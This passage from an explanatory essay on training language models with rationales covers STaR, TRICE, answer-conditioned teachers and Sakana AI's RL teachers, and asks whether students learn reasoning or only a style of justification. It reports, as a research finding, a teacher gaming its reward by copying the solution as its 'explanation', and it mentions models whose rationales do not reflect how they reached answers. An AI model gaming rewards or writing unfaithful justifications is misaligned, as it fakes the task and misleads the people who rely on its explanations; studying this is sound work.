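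These results come from small student models and questions that a model can often answer without writing a rationale first. Phan and colleagues' model gained far more from learning to write rationales on GSM8K, where a rationale written after the answer would not supply the intermediate calculations in time to help.

### Teachers that start from the solution

Several recent methods train a model on reasoning that it writes with the reference answer in view. One prompt in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) instructs the model to "reverse-engineer the logical steps" to a given solution, including error correction and refinement. Reasoning written this way could include the changes of mind that are missing from human explanations. But because the model already has the solution, it may be inventing the errors it corrects.

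*RAVR* (2025) rewards reasoning written with the answer according to how much more useful it is than reasoning written from the question alone. *Efficient LLM Reasoning via Variational Posterior Guidance with Efficiency Awareness* (2026) gives a condition under which knowing the answer should help. If S(r) is the usefulness of a rationale and L(r) is the probability that it leads to the correct answer, then

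average S given the answer = average S + Cov(L, S) / p(y | x)

Rationales written with the answer known are therefore at least as useful on average as those written without it, provided the covariance isn't negative, that is, when rationales more likely to reach the right answer aren't generally less useful. The covariance can be negative. Suppose r1 is a lucky shortcut with usefulness 0.5 as an example of reasoning, and r2 is a careful argument with usefulness 0.8 that usually goes wrong at the end. Learning that the answer is A shifts probability toward r1, and the average usefulness falls from about 0.61 to 0.53. The result also assumes that rationales occur in the exact proportions p(r | x, y), which a model prompted with the answer may not produce.

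Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, work at the company Sakana AI and train the teacher itself. The teacher receives a problem and its solution and writes an explanation. Its reward is roughly

log p_student(solution | problem, explanation) − 3 · D

The first term is high if a student model assigns the solution a high probability given the rationale. D measures how much the teacher's word probabilities, given the solution, differ from the student's without it. It penalises steps that someone who had only the problem would not expect. The two terms correspond to the two factors in Bayes' rule, p(y | x, r) and p(r | x). If D had a weight of 1 and both terms were totals instead of averages per word, the best possible teacher would write each rationale with probability p(r | x, y).

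The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter student models on the explanations and tested them on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. The models averaged 49.5%, up from 39.2% before this training. Students trained on edited reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, averaged 46.6%. The 2.9-point lead over those students is small, and more than a third of it comes from one problem in a 30-problem mathematics test.

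The result without the penalty D is more convincing. Without it, the teacher learned to repeat the solution as its explanation, which makes the solution very likely without explaining anything. Its students averaged 34.1%, worse than before training. For a programming problem that asks how many sheets of paper are needed to print N pages on both sides, the "reasoning" was a copy of the finished solution, including the formula. The fully trained teacher's explanation works through five pages and then four before it gives the formula, so it reads like somebody working out the answer, even though the teacher had the formula from the start.

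The teacher could also explain problems that it would probably fail to solve. It began as the same 7-billion-parameter model as the students, which solved only 10% of the mathematics competition problems. Its explanations can therefore be good teaching material even if they don't record how anybody found the solution.

### Reasoning or the style of justification?

Higher accuracy alone doesn't show that a student model has learned to reason, since Wadhwa and colleagues' students improved without using their rationales at all. Readers' preferences don't show this either. Crowdworkers were 74% more likely to prefer STaR's rationales to human-written ones, but Zelikman and colleagues don't take this as a sign of human-level explanation. The comparison used only questions the model had answered correctly, and it measured how convincing the rationales were.

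On GSM8K, Phan and colleagues' model did much worse after training on human rationales than after training with TRICE. They suggest that learning to reproduce a text may emphasize style over substance, because most of the information in a written argument is about how the writer expressed it. A model that learns from its own filtered rationales already writes in their style, so training can focus more on which steps lead to right answers.

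Problems harder than those in the training data are a better test. Zelikman and colleagues' model solved many sums of nine- and ten-digit numbers, although it had never trained on sums that long. A model that had learned only the format of worked addition would get the digits wrong. Filtering rationales by whether they reach the correct answer also works well for addition, because one wrong digit in the working almost always makes the total wrong. The same filter lets through much more bad reasoning on multiple-choice questions.

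Another test is to train one student model on good rationales and another on equally fluent rationales with a false step in the middle, keeping the final answers the same. If both students do equally well on new problems, they learned little from the steps. Shuffling the words in the rationales is a cruder test because it destroys the style along with the argument. Giving each example another example's rationale, as Ross and colleagues did, is also cruder because a mismatched rationale is much easier to spot than a single false step.

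If a student explains before it answers, a researcher can also test it after training by inserting a mistake into its rationale, as Lanham and colleagues did with their model. A student that has learned only to justify answers may give the same answer despite the mistake, like the model that gave the correct answer after unrelated reasoning.
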